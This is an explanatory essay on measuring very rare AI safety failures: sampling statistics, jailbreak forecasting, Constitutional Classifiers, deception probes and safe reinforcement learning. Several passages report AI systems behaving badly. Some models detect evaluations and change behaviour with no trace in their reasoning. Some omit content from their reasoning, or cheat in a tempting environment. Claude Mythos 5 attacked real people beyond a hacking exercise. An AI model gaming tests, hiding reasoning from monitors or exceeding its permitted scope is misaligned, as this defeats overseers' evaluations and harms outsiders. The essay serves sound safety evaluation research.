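Changing a system weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Suppose the old version of the car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the engineers are 99% sure that the new version is no worse, they still need about 19 million more miles. If they are only 80% sure, they need about 170 million. This is a problem for AI companies, which may release several versions of a model in a year.

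Researchers disagree somewhat about how pessimistic to be. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for being "candid rather than conservative", because cautious bounds can lead to bad decisions later. For example, a company that treated a cautious bound of 0.3% as the assistant's expected failure rate might replace the assistant with a worse product whose bound was lower only because it had been tested for longer. Zhao and colleagues agree that caution can go wrong, since the most pessimistic assumption for one question can give an optimistic answer to another. They propose working out the worst case separately for each question.

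### Testing where failures are likely

Importance sampling also reduces the number of trials needed, by testing more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. Suppose one dangerous request in 1,000 has some unusual phrasing, and the assistant fails on 10% of those and never on the rest. Its overall failure rate is one in 10,000. A test of 1,000 dangerous requests drawn at random would include about one with the unusual phrasing and would find no failures about 90% of the time.

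A tester who suspected the phrasing could use it in 500 of the requests and draw the other 500 from ordinary use. About 50 would fail. To correct for oversampling the phrasing, the tester weights each failure by that kind of request's share of ordinary use divided by its share of the test. Here the weight is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. Fifty failures with that weight add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 trials gives the correct rate of one in 10,000.

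But the assistant may also fail on a second phrasing that nobody has thought of. Because only half of the test now consists of ordinary requests, it is less likely to find this weakness than a test made up entirely of them. If the ordinary half produces no failures, it supports an upper bound of only 0.6% on the rate of unforeseen kinds of failure.

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends keeping some ordinary cases in the test for this reason. DNV describes trials on simulated cruise control and a simulated drone, which first used a statistical model to search for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. The weighted tests then gave tighter bounds than ordinary random testing. DNV adds that the bounds hold only if the simulator resembles the real system and the tester's assumptions about ordinary use are accurate.

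Tests of language models can sample both requests and replies. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes an early study of unusual inputs, in which importance sampling worked better than random sampling on small models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, hold the request fixed and look for rare replies. They adjust the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often, then sample replies from this version and weight each one by the original model's probability of writing it.

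On standard sets of harmful requests, this method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas 500 clean replies from the original model would give an upper bound of 0.6%. The reduction depends on the unsafe version failing in the same ways as the original. If the original has a kind of harmful reply that the unsafe version almost never produces, the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 replies per request, which is enough to confirm a rate of one in 1,000 but provides little evidence about a rate of one in a million.

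### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that for advanced AI the whole effort is hopeless, because the tolerances society will require lie beyond what anyone can verify. The part of the argument that concerns verification runs as follows:

1. More capable AI can do more harm, so society will tolerate a smaller probability of failure.
2. For high-stakes systems, that tolerance will be one in a billion or less.
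3. Observing a disaster that has probability p takes more than 1/p samples.
4. Checking whether a system is safe is "coNP-complete". In problems of this class, a single counterexample settles the matter, but nobody knows a method that can quickly confirm in every case that no counterexample exists.
5. Nobody can therefore verify that a highly capable system meets the tolerance.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which does not support the conclusion. To prove this step, Yao takes a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables and builds a system that behaves safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for that input. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ possible inputs, and checking that is coNP-complete. This proves the step for perfect safety, but if the formula is false anywhere, the system fails on at least one input in 2ᵐ, so the proof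 applies only to tolerances smaller than 2⁻ᵐ.

For inputs of m bits, the proof covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ. One in a billion is that small only when inputs are at most 29 bits long, and a computer could try all of those, since there are at most 537 million. For inputs of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, the tolerance must be below one in 10³⁰. This intractable region shrinks as inputs get longer, so one in a billion ends up well outside it, although Yao writes that it falls inside for any sufficiently complex system. The argument could work if society's tolerance shrank exponentially as inputs grew longer. Yao argues that the tolerance approaches zero but doesn't show that it falls anywhere near that fast.

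Two other results meant to close this gap also fail. The first is a theorem that is meant to extend the impossibility results from perfect safety to any non-zero tolerance, but its proof assumes that every system meeting a loose tolerance also meets a strict one, when the reverse is true. The second is a system with a cryptographic backdoor that is supposed to be practically impossible to detect. By Yao's description, the backdoor triggers on about half of all inputs, so a set of 20 random tests would miss it only about once in a million attempts.

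Yao argues that worst-case results matter in practice because a capable, misaligned system will search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, so every deployment becomes a worst case. This argument conflates two meanings of "worst case". An opponent who can choose the worst input does make a low average failure rate much less reassuring. But the complexity result concerns the hardest systems to check among all possible systems, and a clever opponent does not make a particular model one of them.

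Only the third step, on the number of samples needed, carries over to real systems. It uses the rule of three again, which does not depend on input length. Three billion independent trials without a failure support an upper bound of one in a billion on the failure rate of a system of any complexity. If each trial cost one cent to run and grade, the test would cost $30 million, which is a lot for a test but affordable for a large AI company. Finding that many independent, realistic trials would be harder than paying for them.

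Whether that is enough depends on whether the one in a billion is per decision or per hour. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second, with one catastrophic failure per billion decisions, would fail every 11.6 days. To meet aviation's tolerance of one in a billion per hour, the same system could fail on no more than about three decisions in 10¹⁶. Showing that by sampling alone would take about 10¹⁶ trials without a failure, which would cost about $100 trillion at one cent each.

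## Do test results carry over to millions of uses?

The chat assistant's developer sent each test request once, but some users will send the same dangerous request again and again. If each attempt draws a harmful reply with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model gives a harmful reply at a rate of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 63% over 1,000 independent attempts and more than 99.99% over 10,000. A developer who wanted at most a 1% chance of any harmful reply in a year's million requests would need a failure rate of about one in 100 million. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 300 million trials with no harmful replies.

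The expected number of failures is the number of requests (k) times the average failure rate (p). A million requests a year at a rate of one in 1,000 would produce an expected 1,000 failures a year. This holds even if the attempts are related to each other, as long as the average rate is right. The chance of at least one failure also depends on whether the attempts are independent, and real attempts depart from independence in ways that can raise or lower that chance.

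### Stubborn prompts and attackers who learn

Two hypothetical assistants, one erratic and one consistent, each give harmful replies to 0.1% of dangerous requests. The erratic assistant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering any such request, while the consistent one always answers the same 0.1% of them and always refuses the rest. For each assistant, a test that sends 1,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests once each has a 37% chance of finding no harmful replies.

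Suppose someone gets a refusal and sends the same request another 1,000 times. The erratic assistant has a 63% chance of complying at least once, while the consistent one will refuse every time. Real models fall between the two, so for a randomly chosen request the formula overstates what an attacker gains by repeating it.

The average failure rate understates what an attacker gains by changing the request. If an assistant always responds the same way to the same request, someone who tries different phrasings will eventually find one that works every time. Anyone who copies that phrasing from a forum will then succeed on the first attempt. The average rate of 0.1% described the original mix of requests, which the attackers have changed.

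### Sampling the same prompt again

Testers can find out how erratic a model is by sending it each prompt more than once. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) did this with 876 harmful prompts and four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and two versions of Qwen. Each model received each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. A second language model graded every reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the 20 replies did not all get the same grade.

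For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority of the 20 replies 92.5% of the time. Larsen concludes that one reply per prompt is too few except at temperature zero, and recommends three or more. But the majority is an odd standard for a safety test, because it hides rare failures. If a prompt draws 19 refusals and one set of working instructions, a tester who sees one of the refusals has a reply that matches the majority. The 92.5% measures how well one reply reveals the model's usual behaviour. Even three replies are too few to find rare failures reliably. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, three replies will miss the problem 86% of the time.

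Larsen also calculated how many attempts an attacker who keeps retrying would need. Of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, 454 produced at least one compliant reply, and for those the median expected number of attempts was two. This figure describes prompts that fail easily, because a prompt that fails one time in 1,000 would rarely fail in 20 samples and be counted among the 454.

Some of the instability has little to do with dangerous help. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable group, with 89% of 112 prompts below Larsen's stability threshold, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. The grader was also inconsistent. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but for nine of those prompts the grader gave the identical replies different grades. If partial help is counted as refusal, the average share of prompts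 whose grade changes falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. Larsen adds that larger models may behave differently.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used fewer prompts but sampled more replies to each. The method is named after a practice in electronics, where engineers run parts hot to expose faults sooner. Broadwater gave four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, about 90 prompts from 18 categories of risk. To represent an ordinary benchmark, Broadwater first collected three replies per prompt at temperature zero, then collected 100 per prompt at the same temperature and fewer at higher temperatures.

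In the benchmark-style test, the open models GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B scored almost the same, 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. In the deeper test, GPT-OSS failed on 7.8% of its replies and Gemma on 19.5%. Broadwater takes this as evidence that a few samples per prompt can hide large differences between models.

However, the extra samples cannot explain most of that contrast. Sampling the same prompts more often at the same temperature makes an average more precise without biasing it. Under Broadwater's scoring rules, the grades from the deeper test would give Gemma a score of about 0.88, and three replies to each of 90 prompts are enough to tell 0.88 from 0.978. Most of the gap probably comes from how the two tests turned grades into scores.

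Measured failure rates also depend on what counts as a failure. Broadwater counted gibberish, along with any answer to a harmful prompt that lacked an explicit refusal, even if its content was safe. Gibberish made up most of GPT-OSS's failures, and missing refusals made up most of Gemma's. If only harmful replies count, the rates fall to 1.3% for GPT-OSS and 5.4% for Gemma. Gemma's rate is then about four times GPT-OSS's, rather than two and a half times.

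Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) applies the same method to the same four models, with about 225 prompts, so it isn't an independent check. With three samples per prompt, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure, while the average failure rate was 14.4%. If every pair had failed at that average rate, only about 63% would have shown no failure. Failures were therefore concentrated in some of the prompts, several of which failed all three times. Three samples per prompt were also enough to show a difference between the models, with one failing about 32% of the time and the other three between 7% and 11%.

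Deeper sampling then found occasional failures on prompts that had looked safe. Under identical settings, some prompts were sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The estimates for most prompts settled only after 20 to 50 samples. This is about what one would expect from small samples, since a prompt that gets three clean replies could still fail as much as 63% of the time, and 100 clean replies lower that bound to 3%. Broadwater also writes that failure probabilities increased with the number of samples. Taking more samples does increase the chance of catching at least one failure, but it should not increase the failure rate per reply.

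With a fixed number of trials, it is better to estimate an average failure rate by sending many different prompts once each, for the same reason that it is better to use many templates. Finding prompts that fail only occasionally requires repeating them. This is seldom too expensive. Broadwater puts the cost of testing 225 prompts at about six cents per model with three samples per prompt, and 95 cents with 50.

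Broadwater multiplies the failure rates by the number of queries to estimate about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma. That estimate would be right if users sent only prompts like the test prompts. But nearly all real users ask for something else, and the few who are trying to cause harm may write more effective prompts than those in the test.

### Forecasting the worst request

Even 100 samples per prompt leave a tester a long way from a million requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to cover the distance by extrapolation. Their method treats a refused request as more than a pass, because a request that the model refuses today may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of drawing a harmful reply each time someone sends it. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability. The forecast then takes five steps:

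1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every request in the test.
2. Keep the ten highest values, since most of the risk comes from the few requests most likely to work.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot it against the logarithm of n, where one request in n has an elicitation probability at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to the number of requests expected in use.
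5. Convert the score at the end of the line back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of a few standard distributions, regardless of how the typical values are distributed. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, under which the points in the third step fall roughly on a line.

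On this scale, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of p by the same factor. Suppose that one in 100 of the assistant's test requests has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the probability is about one in 460 for the worst request in 10,000, one in 60 for the worst in 100,000 and one in 15 for the worst in a million. So even if no test request had more than a one-in-10,000 chance of success, one of the year's million requests could work about once in every 15 tries.

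The same line gives the chance of at least one harmful reply when each request goes in once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This is the formula for repeated attempts, except that each request has its own probability of success. Jones and colleagues found that the probability of at least one success could be high even when no single request was likely to succeed.

To check the method, the researchers had a model write large numbers of requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their versions from before safety training. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value, as did 86% of those that went from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or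 about fiftyfold, so some forecasts were far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous here than ones that are too high, because they can lead a developer to think a release is safer than it is.

Most of these checks measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which the researchers could compute directly from the model without sampling replies. This is a proxy, because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also tried the method on multiple-choice questions in which a model could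 choose to seek power or avoid being switched off. The forecasts of its highest probability of doing so were off by about five percentage points on average.

The forecasts assume that requests in use come from the same distribution as requests in the test. Jones and colleagues state this assumption openly and suggest building tests from past usage or small trial releases. They also acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that users may find new purposes for a model. Even if the distribution stays the same, the line through the ten highest scores can only describe the kind of failure those scores represent. A phrasing too rare to appear in the test doesn't affect those scores, and such phrasings are also a problem for importance sampling. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but they compared its forecasts with real outcomes only up to several hundred thousand.

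Other methods address related problems. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* is about the chance that a model produces one particular word. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to look for rare harmful replies to a fixed request, which could supply the elicitation probabilities needed for the first step. Hughes and colleagues, in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), found that the share of benchmark requests that eventually succeed against a model grows predictably with the number of attempts at each. Their result predicts how many requests will succeed, whereas Jones and colleagues predict how likely the most dangerous one is to succeed. Kazdan and colleagues (2025) similarly predict success over many attempts from results over fewer. Broadwater prefers to measure failure rates directly because such predictions depend on the assumptions used to extrapolate.

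### When the model suspects a test

Repeated sampling and forecasting both assume that a model treats a request in a test as it would treat the same request from a user. That has become harder to assume. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that examines models before their release. In 96% of runs of one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

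This figure shows only that the model considered whether it was being tested, not that it concluded it was or behaved differently as a result. The figure is not a failure rate for the released model, and it does not mean that 96% of the results are worthless. The habit of wondering about tests would matter if the model behaved better when it suspected a test and suspected one less often in real use, but it might make no difference if the model wondered just as often in both settings.

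The figure does show how little of the evidence is free of the problem. Suppose the same share applied to the chat assistant, so that it wrote that it suspected a test in all but 40 of its 1,000 test requests. A developer unwilling to assume that suspicion makes no difference could rely only on those 40 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to about 7%.

In principle, a larger test could fix this, since 25,000 requests would include about 1,000 without any written suspicion. But those 1,000 would have to be typical of real use, and the model's written reasoning would have to reveal its suspicions reliably. Two findings give reason to doubt the second condition. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. The online essay *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes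 research on the internal activity of a Mythos model, which found that the model recognized tests and adjusted its behaviour without any trace of this in its written reasoning. A model that recognized every test and behaved perfectly whenever it did so would pass every trial, whether there were a thousand or ten million.

Whether models behave better when they suspect a test seems to depend on the model and on what it thinks the test is for. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment was a few days'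 work in a single, rather obvious environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a difference in the opposite direction. All six models they studied did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than when making comparable decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or a restriction partway through a long task. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its performance, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one moved its performance substantially in opposite directions. The gaps were largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrong. These findings may also help explain peralice's result, because the added line mentioned what the benchmark measured.

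A model that thinks it is in a test can also do real damage. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), and the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the evaluation. This mistaken belief doesn't fully explain the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed.

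Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation. A model that misbehaves because it thinks it is being tested could do the same in real use if it mistakes the situation for a test. Good behaviour that results from the same belief is weaker evidence of how the model would act without it.

A developer would have to know how much evaluation awareness changes behaviour, and in which direction, to correct a test result for it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of either. The card does report that in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal activity showed it treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. But suspicion could make the model's choices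 more cautious or more reckless, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

Developers can partly measure whether models behave differently in tests and in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models tend to distinguish the two and whether they are able to. If a model cannot tell them apart even when it tries, its suspicion that it is being tested is less of a threat to the results. The more direct approach is to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in use. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to track this. For the chat assistant, the developer could compare refusal rates on common kinds of harmful request, because there are enough of them to count. It could not do the same for a failure that happens once in a million requests, and would have to assume that what holds for the common requests also holds for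 the rare ones.

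## What tolerances do research papers test?

Research papers on AI safety often begin by describing a failure that must never happen, then report experiments that allow some failures. Finite experiments can hardly avoid this, but the failure rate they allow is sometimes far higher than the introduction suggests, and readers may have to search the methods section to find it.

### An injury filter for fan fiction

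In 2021 Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, began building a story-writing system that would never describe anyone getting injured. The researchers used injury as a stand-in for catastrophe because they wanted methods that might one day stop a powerful AI system from ever doing a particular thing, such as killing people or deceiving its developers. In *Redwood Research's current project*, Buck Shlegeris wrote that he was unsure how seriously to take the word "never". He thought the goal was plausibly enough nines of reliability (99.9% is three nines) that the team would have to do "something novel and interesting" to reach it. Paul Christiano, who proposed the project, had in mind 10 to 30 nines, where ten nines means one failure in ten billion.

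In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe the goal for high-stakes systems as "avoiding even a single catastrophic failure". In their system, a language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. A second model, the classifier, scores the new sentence for the chance that it introduces an injury. If the score exceeds about 0.2%, the system discards the sentence and generates another. This threshold rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, yet human raters preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one 49% of the time, almost an even split. The system could tolerate so many false alarms because it only had to generate another sentence after each one.

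The team then used adversarial training, which means finding inputs that fool a model and training it on them. Contractors wrote injury descriptions that the classifier scored as safe, and another language model paraphrased them to produce more examples. In the last round, the contractors had a tool that suggested which words to swap to lower the injury score.

To measure the result, the team drew 100,033 new snippets at random and had people label every one. The labelers found injuries in 2,447, or 2.4%. The classifier missed two of these before adversarial training and two after it. About 74,000 snippets passed the final filter, so the injury rate fell from 2.4% to roughly one in 37,000. Almost all of this reduction came from the ordinary classifier and its strict threshold. The test was too small to show whether adversarial training made random failures rarer.

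With two failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 12,000, or roughly four nines of reliability. Showing ten nines the same way would take about 30 billion snippets without a failure. The team estimated that labelling 30,000 snippets cost about $10,000, so that test would cost about $10 billion.

Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that very low failure rates are hard to measure, and they also timed how long contractors took to fool the classifier. Adversarial training raised the average from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 to 44 without it. Someone sampling at random would have to read tens of thousands of snippets to find one failure, but a contractor using the tool could produce one in under half an hour on average. Doubling the time an attack takes is progress, but it is still far from "not even a single failure".

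The team later said its first announcement of these results had been too positive in tone. After publication, one researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to pass. The researchers concluded that they had fallen well short of their aim. They suspected much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognize its attackers' style. They then moved on to simpler tasks whose results a computer could check.

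### Filters for a real chatbot

Anthropic later built similar filters for its own models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to screen users' requests and the model's answers, using examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards on nearly any question and so could help someone through every step of making a chemical weapon.

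This target is narrower than never giving a dangerous answer, because a trick that extracts only one such answer does not violate it. Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak that got it to answer most of the test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable.

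The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written attacks. Of these, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% against the unprotected model. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and compute use rose by about 24%. The 3,000 hours of failed attacks and the small rise in refusals therefore come from different systems. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a practical version in February 2025, someone found a universal jailbreak within about a week.

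Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), did better on both counts. The new system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or 500 conversations in a million. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is good evidence that universal jailbreaks have become hard to find, but weaker evidence that the system would stop an attacker who needs only one of the eight answers. The 1,700 hours also don't give an upper bound on a failure rate, because the attempts are not independent trials.

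### One per cent of a million

A false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a detector flags by mistake, can look negligible in a paper but be unmanageable in use. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a simple detector to recognize deception from a language model's internal activity. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the detector caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies in their tests.

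Suppose a company runs this detector on one million conversations, of which 100 involve deception by the model. The detector catches between 95 and 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one alert in 100 is genuine, and a person who spends five minutes on each alert would need about 840 hours to review them all.

| Deceptive conversations in a million | Caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are genuine |
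|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500–9,900 | 9,900 | about half |
| 1,000 | 950–990 | 9,990 | about 9% |
| 100 | 95–99 | 9,999 | about 1% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, but the base rate, the share of conversations that are deceptive, differs. A test set in which deception is common doesn't show what that share will be in use. For half the alerts in the bottom row to be genuine, the company would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01% instead of 1%. Whether 1% is tolerable also depends on what follows an alert. A second automatic check might be able to process 10,000 false alarms, but blocking 10,000 honest conversations to stop fewer than 100 deceptive ones would be hard to defend. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider the detector's performance insufficient for a robust defence against deception.

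### Twenty-five unsafe steps

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent, such as a robot's controller, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Because trial and error can be dangerous, some researchers study "safe" reinforcement learning. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, opens with the example that robots working around people "should never cause injury to the humans" while they learn.

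To measure progress, the three researchers built a set of simulated tasks, which the company released as OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). A simulated robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without entering marked hazards or touching fragile objects. Each attempt, or episode, lasts 1,000 steps. A step costs 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost under a limit:

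E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀₀₀] ≤ 25.

An agent may take an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode and still satisfy the constraint. Most of the agents trained for ten million steps, and one that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would take 250,000 unsafe steps.

Ray and colleagues report a "constraint violation" for each method, which counts only the cost above the limit of 25. The best method scored 0.018, on a scale where an ordinary agent with no safety constraint scores 1. The scores can mislead readers who miss the limit, because a score of zero would still allow 25 unsafe steps in every episode.

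There is a reasonable case for this design, since entering a painted circle in a simulator injures nobody and a benchmark needs some limit at which to compare methods. Ray and colleagues leave the choice of limit to the designer of each system. They prefer an explicit limit to a fixed penalty for unsafe acts because nobody can tell in advance how much safety a given penalty will produce. They also acknowledge that standard methods of the kind they tested must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. Such methods could not meet the "never" of the opening example, whatever the limit.

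Other researchers kept the number. *e-COP* (2024), for instance, used 25 as the limit for hazards and 20 for pillars.

### Why an average permits individual violations

A robot that takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode has the same average as one that takes none in 39 episodes out of 40 and is unsafe for all 1,000 steps of the fortieth. The constraint limits only the average, so it treats the two robots as equally safe. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object to this because an average counts rare, severe events the same as frequent, mild ones. They propose a measure based on how many unsafe steps occur in a row, which would distinguish the two robots.

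A limit on average cost constrains individual episodes if it is low enough. Costs are never negative, and any episode with a violation has a cost of at least 1, so the share of episodes with a violation cannot exceed the average cost. A limit of 0.001 would guarantee that no more than one episode in 1,000 contained a violation, and a limit of zero would rule violations out. With a limit of 25, every episode could contain a violation.

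Ray and colleagues list several alternatives that researchers had in 2019. A chance constraint caps the probability that an episode's cost reaches some level. A constraint on conditional value at risk caps the average cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 2.5% of episodes. The two constraints can rank robots differently. The erratic robot does better under a cap on the chance of any violation, because it has an unsafe step in only 2.5% of its episodes, while the steady robot has one in 100%. The steady robot does better on conditional value at risk, because it averages 25 unsafe steps in its worst 2.5% of episodes, while the erratic robot averages 1,000. The designer has to decide whether frequency or severity matters more, which depends on what an unsafe step does to someone.

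Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, reject any limit above zero for safety-critical systems. They argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is meaningfully "acceptable", and that a limit such as 25 suits only gradual processes like battery use or wear. When they gave earlier methods a limit of 15 instead of zero, the agents used the allowance. On the easier tasks, they became significantly less safe without earning much more reward.

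Their own method aims for zero cost. Each update must achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction then available, and the rest of the update is free to improve the reward. They prove that an idealised version, which the practical one approximates, reaches zero cost in the long run if the task has a finite number of states and can be done safely. On seven simulated tasks, the share of episodes without a violation ranged from 66% to 100%. On the four hardest, about a fifth to a third of episodes contained at least one violation. The 100% figure is rounded, since the average cost on that task was very slightly above zero.

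Some older methods were safer on the hard tasks, mostly because they failed at the tasks. When a simulated car had to reach a series of goals, an older method avoided violations in 82% of episodes, compared with 66% for the new one, but its average reward was negative. A chat assistant that refuses nearly everything is safe in a similar way. Wagner and colleagues recommend further safeguards for anyone using their method in practice. Their paper has the strictest objective of these papers and states plainly how far its results fall short.

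### Harmless on average

Developers use a related technique on chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a "reward model" learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot trains to score well with that model. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, added a second model that scores harm. They begin from the requirement that a language model's responses "must not contain harmful content", and their first equation has the same strictness. With C as the harm score, positive for harmful replies and negative for harmless ones, it requires

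C(reply) ≤ 0 for every reply to every prompt.

They then observe that reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this, and replace it with a limit on the average:

E[C(reply)] + d ≤ 0,

where d is a number the developer chooses to make the limit stricter or looser.

This average permits more than the one in Safety Gym, where a limit of zero rules out every violation because no step can have a negative cost. Here, a very harmless reply has a negative score and can cancel out a harmful one. For example, if d is zero and nine replies score −1 while a tenth scores +8, the average is −0.1. The model passes, although one reply in ten is badly harmful.

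The training procedure also uses the average. It subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward, raises the penalty when the average is over the limit, and lowers it once the average is back within the limit. Dai and colleagues consider this an advantage because it keeps the model from becoming too cautious to be useful. It also reduces the pressure to remove the remaining harmful replies.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Human raters judged 53.08% of its replies to the test prompts harmful before the training and 2.45%, or about one in 41, afterward. Many of the prompts were written to provoke harm, so the rate in ordinary use would presumably be lower. The harm scores were also imperfect. The model that the researchers trained to compare all three rounds classified 86% of test replies correctly, and the raters whose judgments it learned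 from agreed with one another about safety two-thirds of the time.

Researchers still use the constraint, although Alpaca-7B is long obsolete. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) restates it with a "predefined safety threshold". *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) calls the constraint the standard objective and uses harm scores from the model that Dai and colleagues built in 2023.

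Several groups have tried to tighten the Safe RLHF constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and provides a probabilistic guarantee. This fixes a weakness, because a model can meet a limit on its training data and miss it elsewhere. But the guarantee covers only the average, which can be under the limit even when one response scores +8.

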